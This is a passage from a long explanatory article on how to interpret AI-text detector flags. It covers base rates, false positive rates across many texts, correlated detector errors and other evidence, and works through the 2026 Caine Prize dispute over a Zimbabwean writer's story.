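| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, summer 2025 | 1.7% | about 6% |
| News in the three national papers, summer 2025 | 0.71% | about 14% |
| Opinion in the three national papers, summer 2025 | 4.56% | about 2% |
| Opinion in the three national papers, 2022–2025 | 0.96% | about 10% |
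| Veteran opinion columnists in those papers | under 0.5% | more than 20% |

The guest column should be compared with the opinion pieces from summer 2025. The figure for all three years includes about 5,000 columns from before ChatGPT and thousands more from its first months, so using it would make a flag look like weaker evidence than it is. The last row is a better guide for a staff columnist at the same paper in the same week. The study found that most authors with flagged pieces were occasional contributors, and that politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most.

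Genre and language can shift the base rate just as much. Pangram flagged 8% of the English-language articles in the newspaper collection but 31% of those in other languages. It flagged 81% of the weather reports from one chain, Advance Publications, so the 9% figure for news as a whole is the wrong base rate for judging a flag on one of those reports.

The figures people quote for "the internet" differ for similar reasons. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* compares its own figure of 24% with Pew Research Center's 10% for English-language pages and the company Graphite's finding that AI wrote nearly half of English-language articles. Pew reported the share of pages flagged, without correcting for errors, and included pages that the 24% figure excludes because they had too little text. Graphite looked at newly published articles, whereas the 24% covers all the pages in the August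 2026 snapshot, many of them years old. The share among new articles is more relevant to an article published last week.

A sensible population is the narrowest group that resembles the text being checked in genre, date and type of writer and still contains a few hundred texts. Ten earlier pieces by the same writer are too few to show how often that writer uses AI. Even if all ten are human-written, the true share could be as high as 26%. If two groups seem equally suitable, it is best to do the calculation with both.

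### Is the reasoning circular?

A sceptic can object that it is circular to conclude that AI writing is common because Pangram flags many texts, and then to conclude that Pangram's flags are probably right because AI writing is common.

The correction formula combines the flagged share with *f* and *s*, which come from texts of known origin, so the estimate isn't circular. If a detector flagged texts at random, it would flag old and new texts at the same rate, and subtracting *f* would leave nothing. Random errors can't explain the results from Reagle's course, where the detector flagged none of the control texts and up to 42% of the texts from later terms.

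The objection is stronger when the false positive rate, *f*, is uncertain, because underestimating *f* makes AI writing look more common and the detector look more reliable. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 2% of a collection. If its makers put *f* at 0.1%, the estimated base rate is 2.1%, and 95% of flags appear to be right. If *f* is really 1% on these texts, the base rate is 1.1%, and 51% of flags are right.

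Control texts from before 2022 can't rule out that *f* has risen since then, for example because people have picked up habits from chatbots. The web-page researchers couldn't tell from their data alone whether more flags after the control period meant more AI text or a worse detector. In a pilot, they let the false positive rate drift freely from one snapshot to the next, and the estimate for the end of the series fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They therefore assumed that the error rates changed only once, and they describe the final figure as conditional on that assumption. A version of the model in which the true share never grew, and worsening detectors accounted for all the extra flags, fitted the data far worse.

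A detector that works differently offers a partial check. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram's open model flagged. That is well above the roughly 3% of old pages that Binoculars flags by mistake, so the two agree more often than chance would produce. But it is far below the 34% to 73% of known AI text that Binoculars catches in tests. The researchers conclude that Binoculars misses most AI text on today's web. Another possible explanation is that many of the open model's flags are wrong. Recent web pages of known origin would show how often each detector is wrong, but nobody has a large sample of them.

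Liang et al. (2025) estimated AI use in 1.1 million scientific papers from shifts in word frequency, without using a detector or classifying individual papers. In its simplest form, the method treats a word as a very weak detector. If a word appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of AI abstracts and 3% of all abstracts, the correction formula gives an AI share of (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. Using many words combined, they estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers by September 2024. A flaw specific to Pangram wouldn't affect these estimates, but they would still be inflated by people who pick up a chatbot's vocabulary.

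The newspaper researchers also fact-checked by hand 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found invented or false claims, such as fabricated quotes and wrong statistics, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the human-labelled ones. This difference would be hard to explain if Pangram were only picking out human writers with a bland or formulaic style.

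Reagle's last term also tests the idea that students now simply write like chatbots. A habit of style should not mostly disappear within one term because a professor announced a penalty. Some students Pangram would have flagged may have left the course or disguised their text, but both explanations assume they had been using AI.

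## What changes when many texts are checked

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, partly because of how many papers it could wrongly flag. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%, and Vanderbilt had sent it 75,000 papers in 2022. At that rate, the detector could have wrongly labelled around 750 of them as partly AI-written (Vanderbilt University, *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector*, 2023).

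The share of a detector's flags that would be wrong depends on how many papers AI wrote, as well as on how many human-written papers the detector would flag. Nearly all of Vanderbilt's 2022 papers predate ChatGPT, so almost every flag on them would have been wrong. By the following spring, the share of wrong flags would have been much lower. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that 3.5% of the 38 million submissions Turnitin had checked since April scored at least 80% AI. If Vanderbilt's students were typical, 75,000 papers would have produced about 2,600 such flags, and at most 750 of those, or 29%, would have been wrong.

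The table treats the two questions separately for a platform with one million human posts. It uses the false positive rate of 0.0041% and the sensitivity of 99.66% that Pangram published for version 4.

| AI posts among the million human ones | Human posts flagged | AI posts flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 41 | about 100 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 41 | 9,966 | 0.4% |
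| 250,000 | 41 | 249,150 | 0.02% |

The detector wrongly flags 41 human-written posts in every row. If the platform doubled in size with the same mix of posts, the detector would wrongly flag 82, but the share of flags that are wrong would stay the same.

Critics and sellers of detectors both like to quote the number of false flags. CUNY Graduate Center's *Reflective Practice* repeats an estimate that a 1% false positive rate would mean 223,500 false flags a year on 22.35 million first-year college essays. Emi calculates that in 100,000 papers, Turnitin would produce 500 false flags and Pangram 4. A university deciding whether to scan everybody's work needs this number, since each false flag could start a case against an honest student, but a lecturer with one flagged essay needs to know what share of flags are false.

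### The chance of at least one false flag

*The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) recounts how Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, calculated the effect of false positives over a four-year degree. Narayanan accepted Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and estimated that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of written work in that time. If instructors scanned all of it, 5% to 10% of students would be falsely accused at some point.

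The formula behind this is short. If a detector's errors are independent, it leaves all *n* of an honest writer's texts unflagged with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is its false positive rate, so

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Human texts by one writer | *f* = 0.0041% | *f* = 0.01% | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% |
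| 500 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.996% |

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts, a blogger who has written 500 posts without AI is almost certain to have at least one flagged. If the rate is 0.01%, this will happen to about one such blogger in 20.

Penn (2026), in *AI Detectors and the Hidden Cost of False Accusations*, uses the same formula with a rate of 0.02%. A student with 60 assignments a year then has a 1.2% chance of at least one false flag each year, and someone who publishes a newsletter every weekday has a 5.1% chance. Penn also imagines 200,000 American students expelled every year. The formula can't support that figure because it gives only the chance of a flag, and universities would have to expel students over a single flag. Pangram's technical report advises against using its detector as the sole judge of academic integrity.

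Narayanan anticipates this reply. He argues that a university can rarely gather further evidence without opening disciplinary proceedings, and that even if it cleared most innocent students, the anxiety and wasted time would be enormous. His estimate of the number of texts is high for this purpose, since it counts separate answers within an assignment and Pangram doesn't accept texts under 50 words. With 150 longer assignments (five in each of 30 courses), a student's chance of at least one false flag falls to 1.5%. At a university with 20,000 honest students, that is still about 300 students falsely flagged in every four-year cohort.

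The share of flagged people who are honest can also be much larger than the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose 18,000 students write everything themselves, 2,000 have AI write everything, and each submits 500 texts. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% and a sensitivity of 98% produces 980,000 correct flags and 900 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is wrong. But the false flags fall on about 878 different honest students. If an official called in all 2,878 students with at least one flag, about 31% of them would be honest.

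One possible remedy is to require several flags before taking firm action. *Gotcha GPT*, an article on integrity in academic writing, recommends flagging a researcher at the first offence, warning them at the second and acting firmly at the third. If errors are independent, only about 22 of the 18,000 honest students would receive two false flags, and probably none would receive three.

### When the same writers are flagged again and again

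Errors are not independent if they come from a writer's habits, because a student whose style resembles a chatbot's in one essay will probably write the next one in the same style. The table compares independent errors with an extreme case in which 1% of honest students have a false positive rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of zero. The average rate is 0.01% in both columns.

| Honest students, of 18,000 | Independent errors | Errors confined to 180 students |
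|---|---|---|
| Flagged at least once | 878 | 179 |
| Flagged at least twice | 22 | 173 |
| Flagged at least three times | fewer than 1 | 158 |
| Total false flags | 900 | 900 |

When errors cluster on the same people, the formula overstates how many people a detector will flag. It also understates the risk to the people the detector tends to flag, giving them a 5% chance of at least one false flag when the real chance is 99%. The three-strikes rule, which looked almost perfectly safe, would punish 158 honest students, and each further flag would look like confirmation of their guilt.

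The average false-positive rate can also be wrong for a writer's genre. Wheeler's *Pangram is good* cites an independent check in which Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 800 legal briefs. At that rate, a lawyer who writes 60 briefs has a 7% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 0.6% at Pangram's general rate of 1 in 10,000. One error is too few to estimate the rate for briefs precisely, and any rate from about 0.003% to 0.7% would be consistent with the result.

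Detector errors can cluster by writer or source. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* names people with a plain style, second-language writers and neurodivergent students as the most likely to face false flags. For web pages, false positives clustered on particular sites. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found much higher flag rates for research abstracts from 2023 to 2025 in fields outside science and engineering, but researchers in those fields may have used AI more. Telling false positives from greater AI use requires several texts per writer from before ChatGPT.

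### Five essays per applicant

For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel obtained all 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant submitted at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The first three rounds serve as controls, although 2022 barely qualifies because its deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release.

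The researchers ran GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 on every essay. The table gives the range of false positive rates across the three control rounds, depending on which results count as a flag.

| Result counted as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
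| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

Accepting GPTZero's low-confidence "AI" results wrongly flags relatively few additional applicants, but counting "mixed" results flags many. In the 2022 round, an admissions office using Pangram would have wrongly suspected 0.5% of applicants if it acted on any essay labelled "AI", and 11.9% if it also acted on "mixed" labels.

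We can also check the formula against these figures. In 2020, Pangram labeled 1.4% of essays "AI" or "mixed". At that rate, the formula predicts that 6.8% of applicants would have a flagged essay, and 6.3% did. In 2022, the essay rate was 2.8%, which gives a prediction of 13.2%, and the actual figure was 11.9%. If the errors had all fallen on a few applicants whose essays were all flagged, the applicant rates would have been as low as the essay rates. So there was little clustering here, perhaps none. This is good evidence against the extreme case in the previous table, at least for "mixed" labels. The evidence is weaker for "AI" labels, which were too rare in the control rounds to show a pattern, and for a blogger with 500 posts.

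The researchers found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. They did find that one careless step in preparing the files had caused hundreds of errors. Software had converted the applications to plain text but left formatting marks, headers and essay prompts in some of them. Removing these changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

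How far the 2025 results can be trusted depends on which label is used. GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" label wrongly flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants in the control rounds. If that rate has not risen, at most about 1.4% of the applicants it flagged in 2025 were flagged wrongly. Pangram gave 63.0% of applicants at least one "AI" or "mixed" label in 2025, and at its 2022 error rate, up to 19% of those applicants could have been flagged wrongly.

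### Texts that somebody picked out

So far the detector has checked everything in a collection. In public disputes, somebody usually chooses a text first. Readers might scan a story that won an award such as the Caine Prize for African Writing because they already thought the prose sounded artificial.

In the admissions study, such a suspicion was weak evidence of AI use. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled AI. When an officer leaned towards AI, GPTZero had labelled the essay AI 67.8% of the time. Since the essays were evenly split, officers were about twice as likely to suspect an AI essay as a human one, if GPTZero's labels are right. Even so, suspicion may already be affecting decisions. The programme ran no detector during admissions, but each AI-written essay was associated with an estimated drop of 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's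 chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

A flag on a suspected text can be less reliable than a flag on a random one, even though suspicion raises the base rate. Suppose a magazine receives 10,000 human stories and 100 AI-generated ones, and a detector flags 10 of the human stories and 98 of the AI ones. Then 91% of flags are right. Now suppose readers suspect a quarter of the human stories and half of the AI ones, and scan only those. The detector flags 49 AI stories. If its errors are unrelated to the readers' suspicions, it also flags two or three human stories, and 95% of flags are right. But if readers and the detector react to the same features of style, all 10 wrongly flagged human stories may be among the suspected ones, in which case only 83% of flags are right.

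Choosing an excerpt creates a similar problem. *Scanning for Pangram errors* estimates that Stephen King's roughly 11.4 million published words would make about 32,000 segments, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per segment would produce about three false flags. A 100,000-word novel has about 280 segments and a 3% chance of at least one false flag. If someone searches the novel for its most suspicious page and posts only that page, a false flag that had a 3% chance of turning up seems to have had a 1-in-10,000 chance. The accuser who scanned a single section of deBoer's post may have done something similar without intending to.

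Checking a writer's whole output also makes at least one false flag more likely, but chance errors can be an unlikely explanation for many flags. Requarth quotes a post in which Pangram's chief executive says the company scanned 871 articles by a Guardian journalist and that Pangram classified nine from two weeks in February as fully AI-generated. If the false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 and errors are independent, there is about an 8% chance of at least one false flag among 871 articles, but almost no chance of nine. A style that repeatedly triggers the detector could produce nine, so it is useful to check the same journalist's articles from before ChatGPT. If the detector flags none of those, the journalist's lifelong style is unlikely to explain the recent flags.

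A third way to get a flag is to check the same text with different detectors, different versions of a detector or different excerpts, because each change gives a new chance of an error. Running the same version again on identical text should normally add nothing. If ten detectors each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one will flag a human text. Including a poor detector can guarantee a flag. Of the 13 detectors that Park and colleagues tested on old academic manuscripts, one flagged every manuscript and another flagged almost none.

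James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal got conflicting results for three opinion pieces in the newspaper study's database, according to Requarth. The database labelled two "mixed" and one "AI". On Pangram's website, one of the "mixed" pieces came back 100% human, the other 100% AI, and the "AI" piece 44% AI. Taranto thought this discredited any accusation based on Pangram, which goes too far, because the study had used version 2.0 and the website was probably running a version 3 release. But a critic or a defender of those writers could have quoted whichever result suited them. Requarth, who cited the episode against Pangram, later added a correction saying that it is quite accurate on fully AI-generated text.

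### When two detectors agree

*Gotcha GPT* advises professors to use as many detectors as possible. If professors accuse a student only when every detector flags the essay, each extra detector should reduce false positives. Two detectors with false positive rates of 1% would both flag only 1 human text in 10,000 if their errors were independent.

Requiring two detectors to agree removes fewer false positives if they tend to misjudge the same texts. If 1% of 100,000 texts are AI-generated, and a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, 49% of its flags are right. The table shows what happens when two such detectors must agree, assuming they catch AI texts independently.

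| Share of one detector's false flags that the other repeats | Human texts flagged by both | AI texts flagged by both | Joint flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 903 | 99% |
| 10% | 99 | 903 | 90% |
| 50% | 495 | 903 | 65% |
| 100% | 990 | 903 | 48% |

Multiplying the error rates gives the top row. If the detectors share only a tenth of their false flags, the number of innocent writers flagged by both is ten times the number in that row. If they share all of them, the second detector clears none of the innocent writers flagged by the first.

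The detectors of early 2023 shared many of their errors, so seven matching verdicts on a student's essay were largely one measurement repeated. Schnell recounts that in the TOEFL test by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, their average false positive rate of 61.3% would have led all seven to flag only about three. The 18 essays had unusually predictable wording. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of all 91 essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now worked on them.

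Detectors that work differently can share far fewer errors. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram's open model and Binoculars wrongly flagged the same old English-language pages no more often than chance would predict. That average may still hide shared errors on particular kinds of page, because the two detectors had opposite weaknesses. On English-only pages, Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of the shortest and 1.3% of the longest, while the open model wrongly flagged 3.7% and 5.9%. Such differences reduce the overlap across a whole collection, but they don't help a writer whose prose both detectors wrongly flag.

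The same two detectors tended to miss the same AI-generated texts. In a benchmark of 2,891 such texts, about 380 got past both detectors, compared with about 220 if their errors had been independent. Two "human" results are therefore weaker evidence that a person wrote the text than the separate miss rates suggest, even when the detectors come from different developers.

Measuring how strong the evidence is when two detectors agree on a particular kind of writing requires running both on the same control texts and counting the texts that both falsely flag. It would take about 30,000 control texts with no joint flag to show that the two detectors jointly flag fewer than 1 human text in 10,000. A university that found no joint flags in 500 old essays could show only that the joint rate is below about 0.6%.

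## From a flag to a judgement about a writer

A detector flags two students' essays. One student had a chatbot write the whole essay, and the other wrote her own and asked a chatbot to smooth the English. Both flags may be correct, but if the university allows help with language, only the first student broke a rule. Anyone who wants to accuse a writer of breaking a rule first has to find out how the writer used AI and whether the rule forbade it.

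### Editing or writing?

A flag is poor evidence of how a writer used AI. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, published in August 2026, researchers at the University of Notre Dame collected 642 abstracts of papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produce three new versions of each. For the version with the lightest editing, the model improved the prose using only the abstract. For the second, it could also use the article, and for the third it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers ran Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on the originals and the new versions, and counted a score of 0.50 or higher as a flag.

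| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Reworded by AI from the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Reworded by AI with the article to hand | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013–15, which are control texts. A flag on this kind of writing is therefore strong evidence that a model worked on the wording. But Pangram was only about 1.5 times as likely to flag an older abstract written by AI as one lightly reworded by AI. If a journal received equal numbers of each, about 60% of the flagged abstracts would be AI-written and 40% would be authors' own work that AI had lightly reworded. GPTZero's ratio of 2.2 is not much better.

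The researchers didn't know how each abstract had been written, so they used proxy labels, marking every original "human" and every version from Gemini "AI". For the lightly edited abstracts they also used a second label, "human", because a person wrote the original. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the older edited abstracts, and these flags count as correct detections under the first label but false positives under the second.

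They prefer the second label when discussing punishment, because the research and ideas are the author's and many institutions allow AI to polish language. A defender of Pangram could reply that the flags are correct, since Gemini had rewritten the prose. Its instructions asked for better, more human-sounding writing with at least some changes, and didn't limit it to correcting grammar. The 64% to 80% is therefore a flag rate for AI rewording, and the rate for a spelling check could be far lower. The flags are correct as evidence that AI shaped the wording, but not as evidence that it did the author's work.

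The cut-off of 0.50 also includes scores that Pangram labels "moderately AI-assisted" in version 3.3. If version 3.2 used the same bands, the scores described some of these flagged abstracts accurately.

The researchers then ran every version through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to get it past detectors. Afterwards, Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of the versions Gemini had produced. The researchers conclude that an honest author who has AI polish a draft runs a higher risk of punishment than someone who disguises an AI-written draft. That holds for these versions of the detectors and this humanizer, although nobody checked whether the disguised abstracts kept their meaning.

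In *Interpreting Pangram*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) writes that people who use a language model as a writing assistant will probably have seen Pangram rate their posts 100% AI, "even though you don't feel like they are". He explains in his *AI Transparency Statement* that he uses models on his blog to refine grammar, clarity and style, and to try out ideas, but that the substance and original thinking are his own.

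A 100% rating is compatible with that account. Pangram's percentage is a share of the text, so it can reach 100% if a model has polished every paragraph without contributing any ideas. Ronacher also broke no rule, since he publishes on his own site and tells his readers what he does. The same rating on an application essay for a programme that bans AI would be evidence that the applicant broke the ban.

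He also tried the reverse. He had Claude Opus 5 write a short political post, which Pangram rated 100% AI, and then rewrote it paragraph by paragraph without a model, keeping the structure and the ideas. By his account, he changed every sentence and used a model only to fix typos at the end. Detectors will usually pass a text like this, in which a person has put a machine's argument into their own words. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 passed nearly all such documents. A student may therefore get a clean result after breaking a rule against getting ideas from AI, or a score of 100% after using AI only for editing that the rules permit.

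### What other evidence is worth

The Notre Dame researchers recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation of the work. Each of these has a likelihood ratio, just as a flag does. For evidence that points towards a human author, it is

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the person wrote the text) / P(evidence, if AI wrote it)

Suppose 80% of students who wrote their own essay could show a version history in which the text grows over several days. Suppose 10% of those who used a chatbot could also show one, because they had retyped its essay in stages. Having such a history would then count in a student's favour with a likelihood ratio of 8 (80% divided by 10%). Not having one would count against the student with a ratio of 4.5 (90% divided by 20%).

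If only 30% of honest students keep a draft history, showing one divides the odds that a student used AI by 3, while lacking one multiplies them by just 1.3. Missing drafts are therefore serious evidence only where nearly every honest writer would have them, such as in a course whose teacher required them from the start.

As with two detectors, a reader can multiply these ratios only if the errors are independent. The table shows which kinds of evidence are independent of a detector's score and how someone could fake them.

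| Evidence | Independent of the score? | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Version history or saved drafts | Yes | Retype AI text in stages, or ask a chatbot for rougher versions |
| File metadata, such as dates and editing time | Yes | Change the file's properties or the computer's clock, or leave the file open |
| Emails with editors or friends | Yes | Hard to do afterwards, because other people hold copies |
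| Interview with the writer | Yes, if the interviewer doesn't know the score | Study the text and prepare answers |
| Earlier work by the writer | No, if the same detector checks it | Hard to do for work published before ChatGPT |
| Experienced readers | Only partly, because they judge the same prose | Remove familiar signs of AI writing |

Drafts and metadata are independent of the detector but not of each other. Someone who retypes a chatbot's story over three weeks creates both drafts and matching dates. An investigator who multiplied a factor of 8 for the drafts by another 8 for the dates would therefore count the same evidence twice. Emails are harder to fake, but they often show only where an idea came from, since a person can discuss a story with a friend for months and still have AI write it.

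Testing a writer's earlier work can help show whether their natural style triggers the detector. One clean result on an old story is weak evidence, because a writer whose style triggered the detector half the time would still get a clean result half the time. Clean results on ten stories would be much better evidence, because such a writer would get ten only about once in 1,000 tries.

The five admissions officers who judged application essays were only about twice as likely to suspect an AI essay as a human one. People who often use chatbots to write can do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors…*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave five such people 300 non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated. The group's majority vote was right on 299. Even if the one error was a human-written article, its false positive rate is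 probably below about 3%, which gives an "AI" verdict a likelihood ratio of at least 30 or so.

That figure is for five people voting together, and a single reader will be less reliable. Longreads (2026) also describes Russell as a research scientist at Pangram, a detector company. A more serious limitation is that the articles were non-fiction. Ghosal (2026), in *The Melodrama of AI Authorship*, argues that people mistake features of postcolonial melodrama for AI writing, and that this reflects a cultural bias. If so, a panel that rarely errs on magazine articles could err much more often on a short story from Harare.

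### The Caine Prize case

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing on October 6, 2026, according to CNN's *'An impossible argument to win'* (2026). His story, "The Blue Fighter", is about a father in suburban Harare who ruins his family's finances by buying exotic fish.

On October 11 The Atlantic published the journalist Vauhini Vara's article *Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI*. ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026) reported that Pangram had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem. allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026) quotes Vara as also calling the story "maudlin and full of tired tropes".

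She gave further reasons in a radio interview, reported in the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). The story had many metaphors and many sentences built on a contrast, such as one describing the mother's mood as "not with anger, but with the quiet resignation" of someone who had expected the moment. A story that Kundizeza had published in 2021 came out as 100% human, and Vara found its tone so different that someone else might have written it. She had also run the earlier Caine winners through Pangram, which rated them all 100% human.

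Poor quality is weak evidence, because people write plenty of bad fiction. Suyi Davies Okungbowa, a novelist who teaches creative writing, reads hundreds of maudlin undergraduate stories a year. In Literary Hub's *Whose Language?* (2026), he calls it hasty to conclude that a bad story is machine-made. The metaphors and contrasts are somewhat better evidence, but Pangram scored the same prose, so they are not fully independent of its score.

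The 2021 story is a single text, and Kundizeza answered the point about tone. He said writers don't work from one fixed template, and that anyone who doubts a writer can change style or improve over five years misunderstands the craft.

The earlier winners are Vara's best additional evidence because they come from the same prize and genre. The Atlantic later put their number at 25, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). If Pangram routinely mistook African literary fiction for AI, it should have flagged several of them. But 25 clean results rule out only false positive rates above about 11%, far higher than the rate Pangram reports for web text.

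Kundizeza denied the allegation on October 13. "For the avoidance of doubt, I wrote The Blue Fighter," he posted on X. He had already told the BBC how the story began. At an event in Ghana, he heard the South African poet Vangile Gantsho read a poem about her father's obsession with building fish tanks, and he combined it with details from his own life around 2002, when Zimbabwe's economic troubles began. His father was an accountant who quit his job to grow tomatoes. He said in his statement that the story had "a concrete, documented history" and set out how it had developed.

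Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's board of trustees, said she first heard of the allegation on a Friday, two days before the article appeared. She wished The Atlantic had investigated for longer. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026) reports that she told Vara she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine" and would believe Kundizeza if he said he was telling the truth.

Susi Owusu, the Caine Prize's interim director, led the month-long review, which is described in a statement on the prize's *Press* page. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the 2026 judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza and the magazine also supplied documents showing how the story had developed from the first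 idea in April 2025 to completion in June, after considerable communication with the poet who inspired it.

On November 11 the board announced that the review had found "no evidence that the story was produced using generative AI". It upheld the award and declared the matter closed. Kundizeza said he was relieved and called the allegations "not necessary in the first place", as Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*.

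The board also changed its rules for the 2027 prize. Publishers must make a declaration about AI for every story they submit, and shortlisted writers must make one too. Judges will get guidance on how to assess and raise concerns, and the prize will publish the process for reviewing them. For 2026, Wakatama said, writers had vouched that their work was original. A promise of originality plainly excludes a story written by a chatbot, but it leaves unclear whether a writer may ask a chatbot to tidy a sentence. The new declarations and their accompanying policy can settle such cases in advance.

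### Objections to the review

One could object that the prize investigated its own winner, and that its chair had said beforehand she would take his word. The board also had a reputation to protect, whichever way it decided. But someone outside the prize analysed the metadata, and the magazine's records came from a second organisation. Wakatama said the prize had a duty to look at such concerns "carefully and fairly".

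The statement is also too short for outsiders to judge the strength of the evidence. It doesn't name the investigator, explain where the 27-hour figure came from, or describe how the four drafts differ. Drafts that show scenes appearing, moving and changing over two months would be much stronger evidence than four nearly identical files. Unlike its critics, the board has seen the drafts. But drafts are private, and a prize can have good reasons not to publish them.

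Finding no evidence of AI doesn't prove that a person wrote the story. How much the finding is worth depends on how likely the review was to catch someone who had used AI. If the reviewers had only asked the author whether he had used AI, it would be worth very little. It is stronger evidence here because they also had drafts, dates and other people's records, any of which could have contradicted him.

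The board's remark that detection tools alone are not a reliable basis for deciding authorship is easier to defend. Pangram itself gives similar advice for academic cases. Vara cited a paper from the Free University of Brussels in the detector's favour, but that paper also describes such tools as an initial flag for further investigation.

The Atlantic defended its decision to publish. It told NPR that when one of the most accurate tools rates a prizewinning story almost entirely AI and all 25 earlier winners human, it is in the public interest to raise the possibility that the tool is right. That is a reason to raise the possibility, but it adds no new evidence about the drafts. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still hold on to the Pangram result, and that anyone who argues against a detector score comes across as "anti-tech".

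Okungbowa has the opposite objection. He asks why people accepted that Kundizeza was innocent only after a forensic review, and why the word of the writer, his peers, his readers and the judges counted for less than a machine's result. A bare denial from any writer is weak evidence because nearly everyone accused of using AI denies it, whether or not they used it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A detailed account is stronger evidence because others can check it, and Kundizeza named a poet and an event in his.

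But part of Okungbowa's objection is about who should bear the burden of proof, and a likelihood ratio can't settle that. He and others also note that the writers accused in this year's prize disputes have mostly been Black or from outside the Global North. Even if a detector is equally accurate for everyone, the accusations will fall mainly on the writers whose work people choose to scan. Vara's scans of earlier Caine winners suggest that Pangram doesn't flag African fiction indiscriminately, but they don't show whether journalists scan winners of other prizes as readily.

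### How strong the drafts would have to be

Pangram may flag a prizewinning story whose writer can produce drafts, dated files and correspondence. If we assume for simplicity that either the writer or AI produced the text, the flag multiplies the odds of AI by its likelihood ratio, and the evidence from the review then divides those odds by a ratio of its own.

With version 4's published error rates, the flag has a likelihood ratio of about 24,300. If 1% of such stories are AI-generated, the odds after the flag are 24,300 to 99, or about 246 to 1 in favour of AI. The evidence from the review would need a likelihood ratio of about 246 in favour of a human writer to make AI and human authorship equally likely.

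Suppose instead that Pangram wrongly flags 0.3% of human stories, the highest rate compatible with its having flagged none of Jabarian and Imas's 1,000 novel excerpts. The flag's likelihood ratio then falls to about 332 and the odds of AI are 3.4 to 1, so evidence for human authorship with a likelihood ratio of 3.4 would bring the odds to even. The table adds a base rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 11%, the highest rate compatible with the results for the 25 earlier winners. The last three columns give the likelihood ratio that the review's evidence needs to offset the flag.

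| False positive rate | Base rate | To bring AI below 95% | To make both equally likely | To make a human author 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0041% | 1% | 13 | 246 | 4,700 |
| 0.0041% | 10% | 142 | 2,700 | 51,000 |
| 0.3% | 1% | none needed | 3.4 | 64 |
| 0.3% | 10% | 1.9 | 37 | 700 |
| 11% | 1% | none needed | none needed | 1.7 |
| 11% | 10% | none needed | about 1 | 19 |

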